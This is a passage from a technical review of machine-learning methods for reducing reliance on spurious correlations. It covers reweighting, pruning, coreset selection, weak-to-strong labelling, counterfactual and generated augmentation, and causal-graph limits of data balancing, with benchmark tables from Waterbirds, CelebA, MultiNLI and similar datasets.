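The result also depends on when the first network stops training. If it stops too early, its errors do not reliably identify the groups. If it trains too long, it memorises the counterexamples and makes few errors to collect. On Waterbirds, 40 to 60 epochs worked well.

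### Clusters in early outputs

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, use the network's outputs instead of its errors, and look at them much earlier. They analysed a two-layer network whose inputs are the sum of a core feature, a spurious feature and noise. After t early training steps, the spurious feature s pushes the output towards class c by an amount roughly proportional to

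t · ‖v_s‖² · (n_cs − n_c′s) / n,

where ‖v_s‖ is the strength of the feature, n_cs and n_c′s are the numbers of examples with that feature in class c and in the other class, and n is the size of the training set. For land backgrounds in Waterbirds, the fraction is (3,498 − 56)/4,795, or about 0.72. If land were equally common in both classes, it would be zero. The core feature adds the same amount to every example in a class, so differences within a class come mainly from the spurious feature.

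Yang and colleagues' method, SPARE, trains a network for one or two epochs and then clusters the examples of each class by the network's outputs. It chooses the number of clusters by how cleanly they separate. It then continues training, drawing examples from small clusters more often and from large clusters less often. Their comparison of worst-group accuracy includes coloured digits, which are handwritten numerals whose colour matches the label 99.5% of the time.

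| Method | Coloured digits | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0 | 62.6 | 47.7 | 28.4 |
| Just Train Twice | 74.5 | 83.1 | 81.5 | 55.8 |
| SPARE | 83.0 | 91.6 | 90.3 | 76.9 |

UrbanCars shows what can happen when a method guesses the groups badly. Just Train Twice missed many of the counterexamples and had to repeat the few it found many times, which strengthened any other correlation among them. When it collected errors after one epoch, accuracy dropped by 8.1 points for cars with an unusual background and by 13.3 points for cars with an unusual object nearby. Collecting errors after two epochs cut the drop for objects to 5.3 points but raised the drop for backgrounds to 23.3. SPARE's drops were 5.3 points for backgrounds and 3.1 for objects. (The paper's figures for SPARE conflict: its reported drop of 8.9 points when both are unusual implies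 a worst-group accuracy of 87.7%, not 76.9%. Either is well above the other methods in the table.)

Yang and colleagues also tried SPARE on Restricted ImageNet, a set of photographs in nine broad classes with no known spurious feature. They looked through the clusters from a few early epochs and found that the network associated green leaves with insects. Resampling raised accuracy on the minority group of frogs from 80.8% to 92.3%, and on the minority group of insects from 91.7% to 92.9%. Just Train Twice reached the same accuracy on the frogs but reduced accuracy on the insects to 75.0%, even though they had tuned it with group labels.

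### Removing the hardest examples

Both methods give more weight to examples that the network is slow to learn. In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) removed some of these examples instead. They began with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and measured each image's difficulty early in training as the distance between the network's predicted probabilities and the correct label. They then drew a line across 100 images of one class (0.2% of the training set) as a spurious feature, and trained a new network.

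When the line was in the 100 hardest images, the network assigned almost every test image of another class to the first class if it had the line. This almost never happened when the line was in the 100 easiest images instead. A network can fit an easy image using the object itself, so the line adds little, but in a hard image the line is the quickest way to reduce the loss.

The pattern was similar in MultiNLI, though adding the spurious feature to easy examples also lowered worst-group accuracy. Mulchandani and Kim removed all sentence pairs with negation words, then added "never" to 100 of the 57,498 contradictions. Worst-group accuracy was 67.4% without the added word, 55.2% with it in the easiest contradictions and 1.0% with it in the hardest.

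They then trained a gender classifier on CelebA faces in which only men wore glasses. Removing the hardest tenth of the men with glasses, which they report was 1% of the training set, substantially improved accuracy on women with glasses. Removing up to 97% of the men with glasses, starting with the easiest, brought no improvement.

That experiment used labels for the glasses. The version without labels removes the hardest examples of every class, whether or not they contain the spurious feature. It also worked on the CelebA task, and on a task where networks mistook dog sleds for skis because both appear in snow. It works when examples with the spurious feature are spread evenly across levels of difficulty, so that the hardest examples include some of them. When the correlation is strong, most examples that follow it become easy and the hardest ones are mostly counterexamples, so removing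 the hardest ones would make the correlation stronger.

For Waterbirds and MultiNLI, Mulchandani and Kim used group labels and removed the hardest examples from the majority groups only. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.8% to 90.9% on Waterbirds and from 65.9% to 75.9% on MultiNLI. In NC State's *New Technique Overcomes Spurious Correlations Problem in AI*, Kim says the technique can be used "even when you have no idea" which spurious correlations a model relies on. The experiments support this claim for weaker correlations, but a developer who knows nothing about the spurious feature has no easy way to tell how strong the correlation is.

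The pruning also has to happen before training. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) trained networks on data with a rare spurious pattern, then deleted every example that contained it and trained them for equally long on the rest. On all three datasets, the networks relied on the pattern about as much as before.

### Scoring core and spurious features separately

A Waterbirds image may be hard to learn because its background is unusual or because the bird is difficult to recognise, and a single difficulty score combines the two causes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) trains two networks to separate these causes. For this dataset, we can call them the background network and the bird network.

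Fazla and Hashemi first train the background network in the ordinary way. After each epoch, they give each example the weight exp(−ℓ/m), where ℓ is its loss and m is the median loss. This favours examples that the network already fits well, so the network relies more and more on the background. They then freeze it and train the bird network, adding the logarithm of the background network's predicted probabilities to the bird network's outputs when they calculate the loss. The bird network has little left to learn from images whose label the background already predicts, so it learns mainly from the others.

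Each image gets two scores, which are its average losses over the training of the two networks. Average loss is a substitute for a memorisation score, which measures how much less likely a network is to classify an example correctly if that example is left out of training. Average loss takes less compute, because computing the memorisation score directly would mean retraining the network once for every example.

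To choose a subset, the method first takes images with a high background score, which are likely to be counterexamples. It fills any remaining space from the other images. For larger subsets, it picks those with the easiest birds, which fits Mulchandani and Kim's finding that difficult core features encourage reliance on the spurious one. For small subsets, it picks from the whole range of bird scores to keep some variety.

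Fazla and Hashemi removed 90% of the training data from each of four datasets and trained an ordinary network on the rest, weighting the classes equally. MetaShift contains photos of cats and dogs taken indoors or outdoors, and UrbanCars-B is a version of UrbanCars in which only the background is spurious. The figures are worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | All data | Random 10% | Hardest 10%, single score | 10% chosen with two scores |
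|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2 | 62.2 | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Coloured digits | 56.6 | 1.8 | 52.7 | 83.4 |
| MetaShift | 73.2 | 66.0 | 35.2 | 79.4 |
| UrbanCars-B | 66.0 | 51.1 | 28.5 | 84.3 |

Gains over training on all the data ranged from 6 to 27 points. Average accuracy fell by about five points on Waterbirds and two on MetaShift, but rose on the other two datasets. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars-B, the chosen subsets did about as well as subsets of the same size selected with group labels. The single score is the one Mulchandani and Kim used. On MetaShift and UrbanCars-B, training on the examples it ranked hardest worked much worse than training on a random sample.

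### Less biased subsets and more robust models

A coreset is a small subset of a dataset meant to train a model almost as well as the whole. Developers usually choose coresets to save computing time, and may unintentionally change how strongly the spurious feature correlates with the label. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested five ways of scoring examples and five selection rules on ten datasets, keeping the classes as equal in size as possible. They measured the bias of a subset by the largest value of P(a | y)/P(a) over all labels y and values a of the spurious feature. This is 1 if there is no correlation, and rises to 2 for a perfect correlation between two equally common labels and two equally common feature values.

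Scores based on a network's errors or uncertainty had the largest effect on the share of counterexamples. Keeping the hardest examples raised it, and keeping the easiest lowered it. On a version of UrbanCars where the nearby object is spurious, the bias of a 10% subset was 1.54 with the hardest examples, 1.92 with a random sample and 2.0 with the easiest. Other scores measure how far an example lies from similar ones in a pretrained network's internal representation. On the same dataset, these gave a bias of 1.92 or 1.93 whichever rule was used, so they barely changed the share of counterexamples.

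Less biased subsets did not reliably produce more robust models. When Dharmasiri and colleagues kept the hardest 40% of examples by prediction error, worst-group accuracy was higher than with a random 40% on six datasets, the same on one and lower on three. On Waterbirds, the hardest 40% gave 74.6% and the random 40% gave 58.2%. On CelebA, the hardest 40% gave 38.3%, the random 40% gave 58.9% and the easiest 40% gave 79.0%.

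The hardest examples did worst in small subsets. They helped only when the subset was larger than about 10% of the data on Waterbirds and UrbanCars, and about 40% on MetaShift. To find out why, Dharmasiri and colleagues built equally biased subsets, with identical numbers from each group but different levels of difficulty. Choosing the hardest examples within each group gave lower worst-group accuracy than choosing at random. Very hard examples may be mislabelled or too unusual to teach the network much about their class. Leaving out the hardest 3% improved some of the smallest subsets, although it made them more biased. The number of counterexamples in a subset is therefore a poor guide to its value unless they also show the core feature clearly.

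### Labels from a weaker model

The labels can also contain the spurious correlation. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker model (the teacher) learns from labelled data and then labels a larger unlabelled set. A stronger model (the student) trains on this newly labelled set. Researchers study this as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The student is often more accurate than the teacher, and the difference in accuracy is called the weak-to-strong gain.

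Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, worked out when this gain disappears. Let a, b and c be the minority group's share of the labelled, unlabelled and test data. In their model, which fits linear functions to fixed features, suppose the teacher and student represent the groups in unrelated ways and unlabelled data is plentiful. The gain is then proportional to

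(p − 1) + s[(c − a)² − (b − a)²],

where p − 1 is the number of dimensions the teacher uses to represent the group feature, and s measures how far apart the groups are in that representation. The gain shrinks as b moves away from a. For example, if minority examples make up 40% of the labelled data, 10% of the unlabelled data and half of the test data, the bracket equals 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08. The student then does worse than its teacher whenever s is greater than 12.5(p − 1), however much unlabelled data it has.

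Experiments on four image datasets, including Waterbirds, showed the same tendency. The gain grew as the unlabelled data became more balanced if the teacher was trained on balanced data, but if the teacher was trained on skewed data, the gain was largest when the unlabelled data was equally skewed, and balancing the unlabelled data reduced it. One likely reason is that a teacher that relies on the background mislabels many waterbirds on land, so adding more of them adds more wrong labels.

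Liu and colleagues then retrained the student on the examples where its own predictions were most confident. They used a loss that penalises confident disagreement with the teacher's labels less than usual, since some of those labels are wrong. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of dataset, model pair and data skew. The mean relative improvement in worst-group accuracy was 21.1% on Waterbirds, 7.7% on photographs of cats and dogs with indoor or outdoor backgrounds, and 3.8% on a set of faces. When the teacher had learned from skewed data and the unlabelled data was balanced, the confident subset contained a smaller share of minority examples. Removing minority examples accounted for part of the improvement in that case, because their labels were unreliable.

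### What these methods still need

Most of these methods still use group labels for tuning. *Just Train Twice* reports that tuning for average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy lowered its method's worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. The method does not need many group labels, though. On Waterbirds, 119 validation images with group labels were enough to reach 86.9% worst-group accuracy, while half as many gave 76.0%.

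SPARE has fewer settings to choose, but in the benchmark tests Yang and colleagues still used group labels from the validation data to decide when to cluster. On Restricted ImageNet they inspected the clusters themselves instead of using group labels. Fazla and Hashemi list their method as using no group labels for training or validation. However, its learning rate, regularisation and training time differ between datasets, and a developer with a new dataset would need some way to choose them.

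Someone also has to decide whether the feature a method finds is spurious. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Let Samples Speak* that methods which treat simple features as spurious fail if the task changes from reading coloured digits to naming their colours. Their alternative looks for examples whose internal representation in the network is closer to the centre of another class than to the centre of their own. In their mathematical model, this separates the groups only if the spurious feature is strong enough. With a 95% correlation, it has to be at least 5% stronger than the core feature. Networks can rely on spurious features that don't separate the groups this clearly, as they did on the glasses in Mulchandani and Kim's experiments.

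## Adding edited, mixed or generated examples

The Waterbirds training set has only 56 photographs of waterbirds on land. Unlike reweighting, augmentation can add new examples, by editing existing ones, mixing them or generating parts of them.

### Two kinds of edit

Imagine a set of film reviews in which most horror films get bad reviews and most romances get good ones. The task is to classify each review as positive or negative, so the reviewer's opinion is the core feature and the genre is a spurious one. An editor can change either:

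| Version | Text | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The worst horror film of the year. 3 stars out of 10. | Negative |
| Label-flipping edit | The best horror film of the year. 8 stars out of 10. | Positive |
| Label-preserving edit | The worst romantic film of the year. 3 stars out of 10. | Negative |

The label-flipping edit trains a model to change its answer when the opinion changes, and the label-preserving edit trains it to keep its answer when the genre changes.

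Either kind can remove the correlation. Suppose 90 of 100 horror reviews are negative and 90 of 100 romance reviews are positive. Adding a copy of each review, edited to reverse its label, gives each genre 100 positive and 100 negative reviews. Adding a copy of each review with the genre swapped instead gives the same counts.

A flipped copy of a review keeps the same actors, plot summary and punctuation but has the opposite label, so none of the unchanged features predicts the label any more, including those nobody had noticed. The danger is that a core feature the editor left unchanged also stops predicting the label. A label-preserving edit changes only the correlation with genre. It carries less risk, but someone has to identify genre as spurious first, and every other spurious correlation remains.

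### Film reviews edited by hand

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) carried out the main early study of label-flipping edits as training data, *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They paid crowd workers 65 cents per revision to edit 2,500 film reviews so that the opposite label applied, without making unnecessary changes. Workers swapped adjectives, hinted at sarcasm and changed star ratings. One changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes".

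Kaushik and colleagues then trained several classifiers on 1,707 of the original reviews, on their revised versions, or on both. The table shows the accuracy of a linear classifier that uses word frequencies and of BERT, a pretrained language model.

| Training data | Linear, original reviews | Linear, revised reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, revised reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
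| 1,700 revised | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 3,400, half of each | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

In the revised reviews, every feature that the editors left unchanged has the opposite association with the label. The linear classifier had learned that "horror" suggests a negative review and "romantic" a positive one. Editors kept these words while reversing the labels, so the learned associations pointed to the wrong label, and the classifier's accuracy on the revised reviews fell to chance. In the combined training set, the original and reversed associations cancelled out, and the words lost their influence. BERT lost much less accuracy on the revised reviews, possibly because its pretraining had included text without these patterns.

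High accuracy on revised reviews is weak evidence by itself, since the combined training set contains reviews edited in the same way. BERT could learn to tell revised reviews from originals with 77% accuracy. Tests on other kinds of text are more informative. Kaushik and colleagues tested five classifiers on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets, and training on the combined set beat training on an equal number of original reviews in 14 of the 15 comparisons. BERT gained 3.6 to 5.1 points on these texts but lost 1.7 points on the original film reviews.

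### Edited sentence pairs against new ones

The same study collected edits for SNLI, a dataset that has the same task as MultiNLI and in which the first sentence of each pair describes a scene. For each of about 1,700 pairs, workers edited the first sentence once for each of the two other labels, then did the same with the second sentence. With the originals, this made 8,300 pairs.

These edits weakened the correlations they targeted. In SNLI the second sentence often gives away the label, because the people who wrote it favoured certain words, for example when writing contradictions. A classifier given only the second sentence reached 60.2% accuracy after training on 8,300 ordinary pairs, but 44.0% after training on the edited set. Always choosing the most common label would score 34.7%.

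Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested whether training on the edited set improved performance on new data. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on the edited set, on the same number of ordinary SNLI pairs (8,300), or on only the 1,700 originals behind the edits, with 20 runs for each training set. On MultiNLI, models trained on the edited set did better than those trained on the 1,700 originals, but no better than those trained on the 8,300 ordinary pairs.

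It did worse than both on a test that adds "and false is not true" to the second sentence, which introduces a negation without changing the correct label. Adding 6,600 edited pairs to the 1,700 originals made the model less robust to negation.

Edited pairs are also less varied, since each one repeats most of its original. The edited set had 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set of the same size. Huang and colleagues conclude that there is no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data if an edit takes a worker about as long as writing a new pair.

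### Core features that editors leave alone

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) offers an explanation. Suppose the first sentence of a pair says that a lady's two children are eating pizza, and the second says that two children are eating. An editor can make the second sentence contradict the first by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If editors always change the verb, the number word appears equally often under both labels, and the model learns to ignore it. Label-flipping edits make a model ignore film genres in the same way.

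Joshi and He work this out for a linear model. The label y is +1 or −1. The core features have mean yμ_r and the spurious features have mean yμ_s, both with independent noise of variance 1. Least-squares regression on such data gives the weights

w = Cov(x, x)⁻¹ Cov(x, y).

Let μ_r and μ_s both have length 1, so that the core and spurious features are equally informative. An ideal edit moves all the core features to the average for the opposite label and leaves the spurious features unchanged. An incomplete edit moves only some of the core features. These carry a share *a* of the core signal, measured by the squared length of their part of μ_r. The table shows the weights as multiples of each feature's mean. Error is the average squared difference from the ideal model's output on a suppressed test.

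| Training data | Edited core features | Unedited core features | Spurious features | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | – | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.17 |
| All core features edited | 1/2 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Incomplete edits, *a* = 0.8 | 0.56 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Incomplete edits, *a* = 0.3 | 0.77 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |

Incomplete edits always remove the model's reliance on the spurious features, but also on every core feature the editors missed. The error is (1 − *a*)/(2(1 + *a*)) with incomplete edits and 1/6 with no edits, so editing increases the error if *a*, the share of the core signal it covers, is below 0.5. (Joshi and He put the break-even point at about 0.77, but their definitions give 0.5.) The model with *a* = 0.3 therefore has a higher error than the one trained without edits, even though it does not use the spurious features.

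They then looked for the same effect in the SNLI edits. They sorted the edits by type and fine-tuned RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of a single type. The baseline used 1,400 ordinary pairs. Each column of the next table gives accuracy on one type of edit.

| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Number changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
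| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Words inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions by four points but lowered accuracy on changed negations by 14. Phrase replacements transferred better, probably because they are a broad category that overlaps with the others. But on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, training with single-word replacements also helped on other types of edit, raising accuracy on changed numbers from 61.0% to 70.8%.

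Edits can also add correlations. Kaushik and colleagues list "no" among the words that workers most often inserted into the second sentence to turn an entailment into a contradiction. Contradiction was already the most common label among SNLI pairs with a negation in the second sentence, and Joshi and He found that the edits made it more common still. On MultiNLI pairs that contain a negation but are not contradictions, accuracy was 63.3% after training on ordinary pairs and 55.7% after training on edited ones. The stronger correlation probably also explains the negation result of Huang and colleagues. The instruction to make no unnecessary changes may have contributed to the correlation, because adding "not" is often the smallest edit that produces a contradiction.

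### Edits written by language models

Language models can now write edits far more cheaply than crowd workers, which weakens the argument from cost. The quality of the edits is less certain. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, had three open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, edit examples from two multilingual datasets. XNLI is a translated extension of MultiNLI, and SIB200 sorts sentences by topic. They fine-tuned a small multilingual classifier with and without the edits, then tested it on ordinary examples and on examples that people had edited. These are the English results when all the training data was in English:

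| Dataset | Ordinary test, no edits | Ordinary test, with edits | Human-edited test, no edits | Human-edited test, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 68.7 | 69.9 to 71.7 | 38 | 26 to 34 |
| SIB200 | 83.8 | 82.8 to 85.9 | 68 | 82 to 86 |

Ordinary accuracy did not show how the edits affected robustness on either dataset. On XNLI, the edits improved ordinary accuracy but reduced robustness, while on SIB200 they improved robustness by 14 to 18 points and made little difference to ordinary accuracy.

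The XNLI drop is weak evidence, though. Every score on the human-edited tests is an even number, as it would be if each test had only 50 examples. If so, the fall from 38% to 34% is a difference of two sentence pairs. Even at 38%, the classifier was barely better than guessing among three labels. When Wang and colleagues trained on six languages and used edits translated from English, the English score on this test rose from 38% to 40%. The gains on SIB200 are larger and harder to attribute to chance.

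Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, used a language model to create spurious correlations in misinformation detection data and to remove them. The model rewrote true and false texts in different styles, for example formal and informal, so that style predicted the correct label in training and the wrong label in the test. The researchers then tried three remedies: paraphrasing every text, summarising it, or rewriting it in a neutral version of the style in question. The table gives BERT's accuracy averaged over 16 datasets. Accuracy was 78.1% without any added correlation.

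| Spurious feature | No remedy | Paraphrase | Summary | Neutral rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 9.1 | 14.7 | 40.0 | 34.9 |
| Tone | 8.8 | 58.6 | 55.9 | 57.1 |
| Word choice | 7.0 | 63.4 | 45.2 | 49.1 |
| Author's apparent age | 73.4 | 71.1 | 71.7 | 71.8 |
| Author's apparent gender | 74.3 | 71.5 | 70.5 | 71.1 |

The remedies recovered much of the lost accuracy, but never all of it, when the style was obvious. Paraphrasing hardly helped with sentiment, presumably because a faithful paraphrase of an angry text is still angry. For age and gender, rewriting lowered accuracy by two to four points. The language model had imitated these styles so poorly that human judges could barely detect them, so there was almost nothing to remove. Wan and colleagues rewrote the test texts as well as the training texts, so the benefit comes at least partly from removing the style from the test input,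 and a developer who rewrote only the training data might benefit less.

### Editing inputs at test time

Some developers cannot retrain a model at all, for example because they have no access to its weights. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, leave the model alone and edit each new input instead. An editor produces one version of the input x for each possible value s of the spurious feature. The final prediction is a weighted average over these versions:

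f(x) = Σ_s w_s M(τ(x, s)),

where τ(x, s) is the edited input, M is the model's predicted probability and the weights w_s add up to 1.

One of their tasks is to tell from a biography whether someone is an attorney or a paralegal, with gender as the spurious feature. Suppose 95% of the attorneys in the training data are men and 95% of the paralegals are women. Under their assumptions, the model's log-odds that someone is an attorney equal an ideal predictor's plus a constant that depends only on gender, which here is log 19 for men and −log 19 for women. If an ideal predictor would rate a biography as 80% likely to describe an attorney, the model gives 99% for a man and 17% for a woman, an average of 58%.

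The answer no longer depends on gender, and biographies with stronger evidence still score higher. Equal weights therefore preserve the ranking, but they distort the probabilities, as the gap between 58% and 80% shows. Matton and colleagues also tried weighting each version by the probability the language model assigns to its text. This improved the ranking when the model had been fine-tuned on both the input text and the label, but worsened it when the model had been fine-tuned on only the label.

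After fine-tuning on labels alone, equal weights raised AUROC on the reversed biographies test from 0.38 to 0.95, the same as fine-tuning on balanced data. The other task was to grade mathematics solutions when the user had added an opinion such as "I think this solution is correct". Equal weights raised AUROC on its reversed test from 0.08 to 0.68, compared with 0.79 for balanced fine-tuning.

The model itself relies on gender as much as before, and only the combined system ignores it. The method also requires knowing the spurious feature and its possible values, and it calls the model once for each value.

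### Mixing pairs of images

Mixup is a general augmentation method that blends two training examples and their labels. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, adapted it to spurious correlations by restricting which examples can form a pair. Their method, LISA, uses the standard formula:

x_mix = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

y_mix = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

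Here xᵢ and xⱼ are two images, yᵢ and yⱼ are their labels written as vectors (one entry per class), and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. LISA alternates at random between two pairing rules:

- **Same label, different background.** A waterbird on water blends with a waterbird on land. The label stays "waterbird" whatever the mixture of backgrounds.
- **Same background, different label.** A waterbird on water blends with a landbird on water. If λ is 0.7, the label is 70% "waterbird", and the background gives no clue to this number.

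Ordinary mixup pairs images at random. In Waterbirds, about 90% of random pairs consist of two majority images, such as a waterbird on water and a landbird on land. A blend of these that is 70% waterbird also has a background that is 70% water, so it keeps the correlation between bird and background. Under either of LISA's rules, every pair in Waterbirds contains one majority image and one minority image. LISA therefore also gives minority images more weight, so the fairest comparison is with other methods that do this.

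| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.7 | 47.8 | 56.0 |
| Ordinary mixup | 56.2 | 46.4 | 67.2 |
| Group reweighting | 88.0 | 83.3 | 69.2 |
| Ordinary mixup with group reweighting | 85.6 | 88.0 | 66.1 |
| Group DRO | 90.6 | 87.2 | 70.0 |
| LISA | 89.2 | 89.3 | 72.6 |

Reweighting gives most of LISA's improvement over ordinary training on Waterbirds and CelebA. LISA scores one to six points higher than reweighting, and group DRO still does slightly better than LISA on Waterbirds.

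Yao and colleagues also trained a second classifier to predict the spurious feature from the networks' outputs, to measure how much information about it remained. On coloured digits, this classifier's accuracy fell from 83% with ordinary training to 58% with LISA. On Waterbirds it fell only from 95% to 90%. Some of the remaining accuracy is unavoidable, because correct bird labels also carry information about a correlated background, but the networks trained with LISA probably still relied on the background a good deal.

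### Generated backgrounds

Image generators can put an object in surroundings that appear nowhere in the dataset. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, do this in four steps:

1. A detection model finds the object and a segmentation model traces its outline.
2. An image generator replaces everything outside the outline, following a text prompt. For Waterbirds, the prompts describe an ocean, a lake, a mountain landscape and a forest.
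3. The original object goes back on top, with softened edges, in case the generator altered it.
4. The detection model checks the result, and the program discards any image in which it no longer finds the object.

Adding two water scenes and two land scenes for each bird expands Waterbirds from 4,756 usable images to 23,780. The share of images whose background matches the bird falls from 95% to 59%.

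Yadav and colleagues combine the new images with other training methods. They first train the network to give similar internal representations to the same object on different backgrounds, much as Zaazou and Thomas did with cut-out birds. They then fine-tune it with balanced groups, followed by group DRO. The table gives the worst-group accuracy they report for their method and the others.

| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
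|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.8 | 61.3 | 74.9 |
| Group DRO | 91.6 | 67.1 | 76.1 |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.3 | 72.8 | 87.3 |
| LISA | 89.2 | 59.8 | 81.9 |
| Generated backgrounds | 92.5 | 81.7 | 87.4 |

On Waterbirds, generated backgrounds have no real advantage over retraining the last layer. Without the step that aligns representations, worst-group accuracy was 89.6%, lower than group DRO achieved with no generated images. Waterbirds already contains some examples of every combination, so generated ones may add little.

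MetaShift and NICO++ are harder tests of extrapolation because the test backgrounds do not occur in training. In this version of MetaShift, the training photographs show cats on sofas and beds and dogs near benches and bicycles, while the test photographs show both animals on shelves. In NICO++, foxes and wolves appear in four settings in training, and in autumn scenes or dim light in the test. The prompts deliberately left out these two test settings. Accuracy was well above that of ordinary training on both datasets, so the networks had learned something that carried over to new backgrounds. But the method clearly beat last-layer retraining only on MetaShift.

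### When there is more than one spurious feature

Label-preserving edits address only the features that someone has thought to edit. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li et al., 2023) found that suppressing one spurious feature can increase a model's reliance on others, as both *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) and *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) report. *Peel, Don't Whack* adds that real datasets contain several spurious features and that any collection of edits covers only some of them.

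Just Train Twice follows this pattern on UrbanCars. Training the first network for longer made the final network more robust to unusual objects but less robust to unusual backgrounds.

Joshi and He's linear model suggests one reason. Suppose that a core feature and two spurious features, A and B, are equally informative. Least-squares regression gives each of them a weight of 1/4. If label-preserving edits then make A independent of the label, its weight falls to zero and the other two rise to 1/3, because only those two still predict the label. The edits therefore increase reliance on B as well as on the core feature, which may make predictions worse if B changes in new data. Label-flipping edits would remove the reliance on both A and B, provided that the editors changed all the core features and neither of the spurious ones.

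A developer may not notice this. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that evaluations mainly check whether a model avoids known shortcuts. A test that varies only A would show complete success here.

### Correct labels, varied edits and coverage

Augmentation worked best when the edited examples had the right labels. For the SNLI edits, Kaushik and colleagues had three other workers check each pair and discarded about 9% of the data. Wang and colleagues had no such check and took each edit's label from the language model that wrote it. They report that edits often failed to change the true label. Sometimes the model returned the text unchanged, or added a "not" that left the meaning unclear. Removing unchanged texts and those in the wrong language improved accuracy in every language they tested, though by only 0.2 points in English. Label-preserving image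 edits are less likely to produce wrong labels, since pasting the original bird onto a new background does not change its species.

Varied edits were more useful than additional edits of the same kind. Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 examples while adding one type of edit at a time, and accuracy on MultiNLI rose with the number of types. When they enlarged the training set instead, edited data beat ordinary data only up to about 2,000 examples. Better pretraining also reduced the benefit. On MultiNLI, edited data made almost no difference to BERT (60.2% against 59.7% with ordinary data) but lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 73.8% to 70.0%. Edits don't have to be minimal. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) generated looser rewrites of film reviews, and in some settings these worked better as training data than the minimal edits people had written.

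The edits also have to cover the feature that changes in the new data. Paraphrasing worked well when the spurious feature was word choice and badly when it was sentiment, because it changes word choice but preserves sentiment. Mixing has a similar limit, since it can only recombine what the dataset already contains. Yao and colleagues tested LISA on versions of MetaShift whose training backgrounds were progressively less like the test background. As the backgrounds grew less similar, accuracy fell from 81.3% to 37.5% with LISA and from 80.1% to 33.2% with ordinary training. LISA's advantage grew with the distance, but at the largest distance both classifiers did worse than random guessing between cats and dogs.

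## When balanced data still leave the wrong dependence

Subsampling, reweighting and augmentation can all make a named spurious feature independent of the label. Even a perfect learner with unlimited data of this kind may use the feature, depending on how the label, the core features and the spurious feature came to be related.

### Four causal graphs

A causal graph has one node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effects. Two variables can be correlated because one causes the other or because they share a cause. In bird photographs, the label causes the core features, since a bird's species determines what it looks like. Species and background are correlated because a third variable, such as habitat, influences both. In other tasks the features cause the label, as when what a review says affects whether shoppers find it helpful.

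Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, used such graphs to work out when joint balancing succeeds. They built one task for each of four graphs and tested every model both on data like its training data and on a suppressed test.

| Task | Training data | Accuracy on data like the training data | Accuracy on suppressed test | Worst group on suppressed test |
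|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with coloured noise | Original | 93.7 | 71.7 | 38.0 |
| Digits with coloured noise | Balanced | 87.1 | 88.0 | 83.6 |
| Helpful reviews | Only labels balanced | 65.8 | 55.8 | 9.2 |
| Helpful reviews | Balanced | 57.4 | 58.3 | 39.9 |
| Digits with noise and a cross | Balanced for noise only | 76.9 | 64.7 | 55.5 |
| Digits with mixed colour | Balanced | 90.3 | 67.2 | 0.0 |

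In the first task, a network decides whether a handwritten digit is at least 5. The top of each image contains red or blue noise, and red appears with 95% of the digits below 5 but only 10% of the rest. The label causes the digit's shape, but is related to the colour only through a hidden common cause. Balancing the data more than doubled worst-group accuracy, and a simple classifier could no longer recover the colour from the network's internal features (its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 49%).

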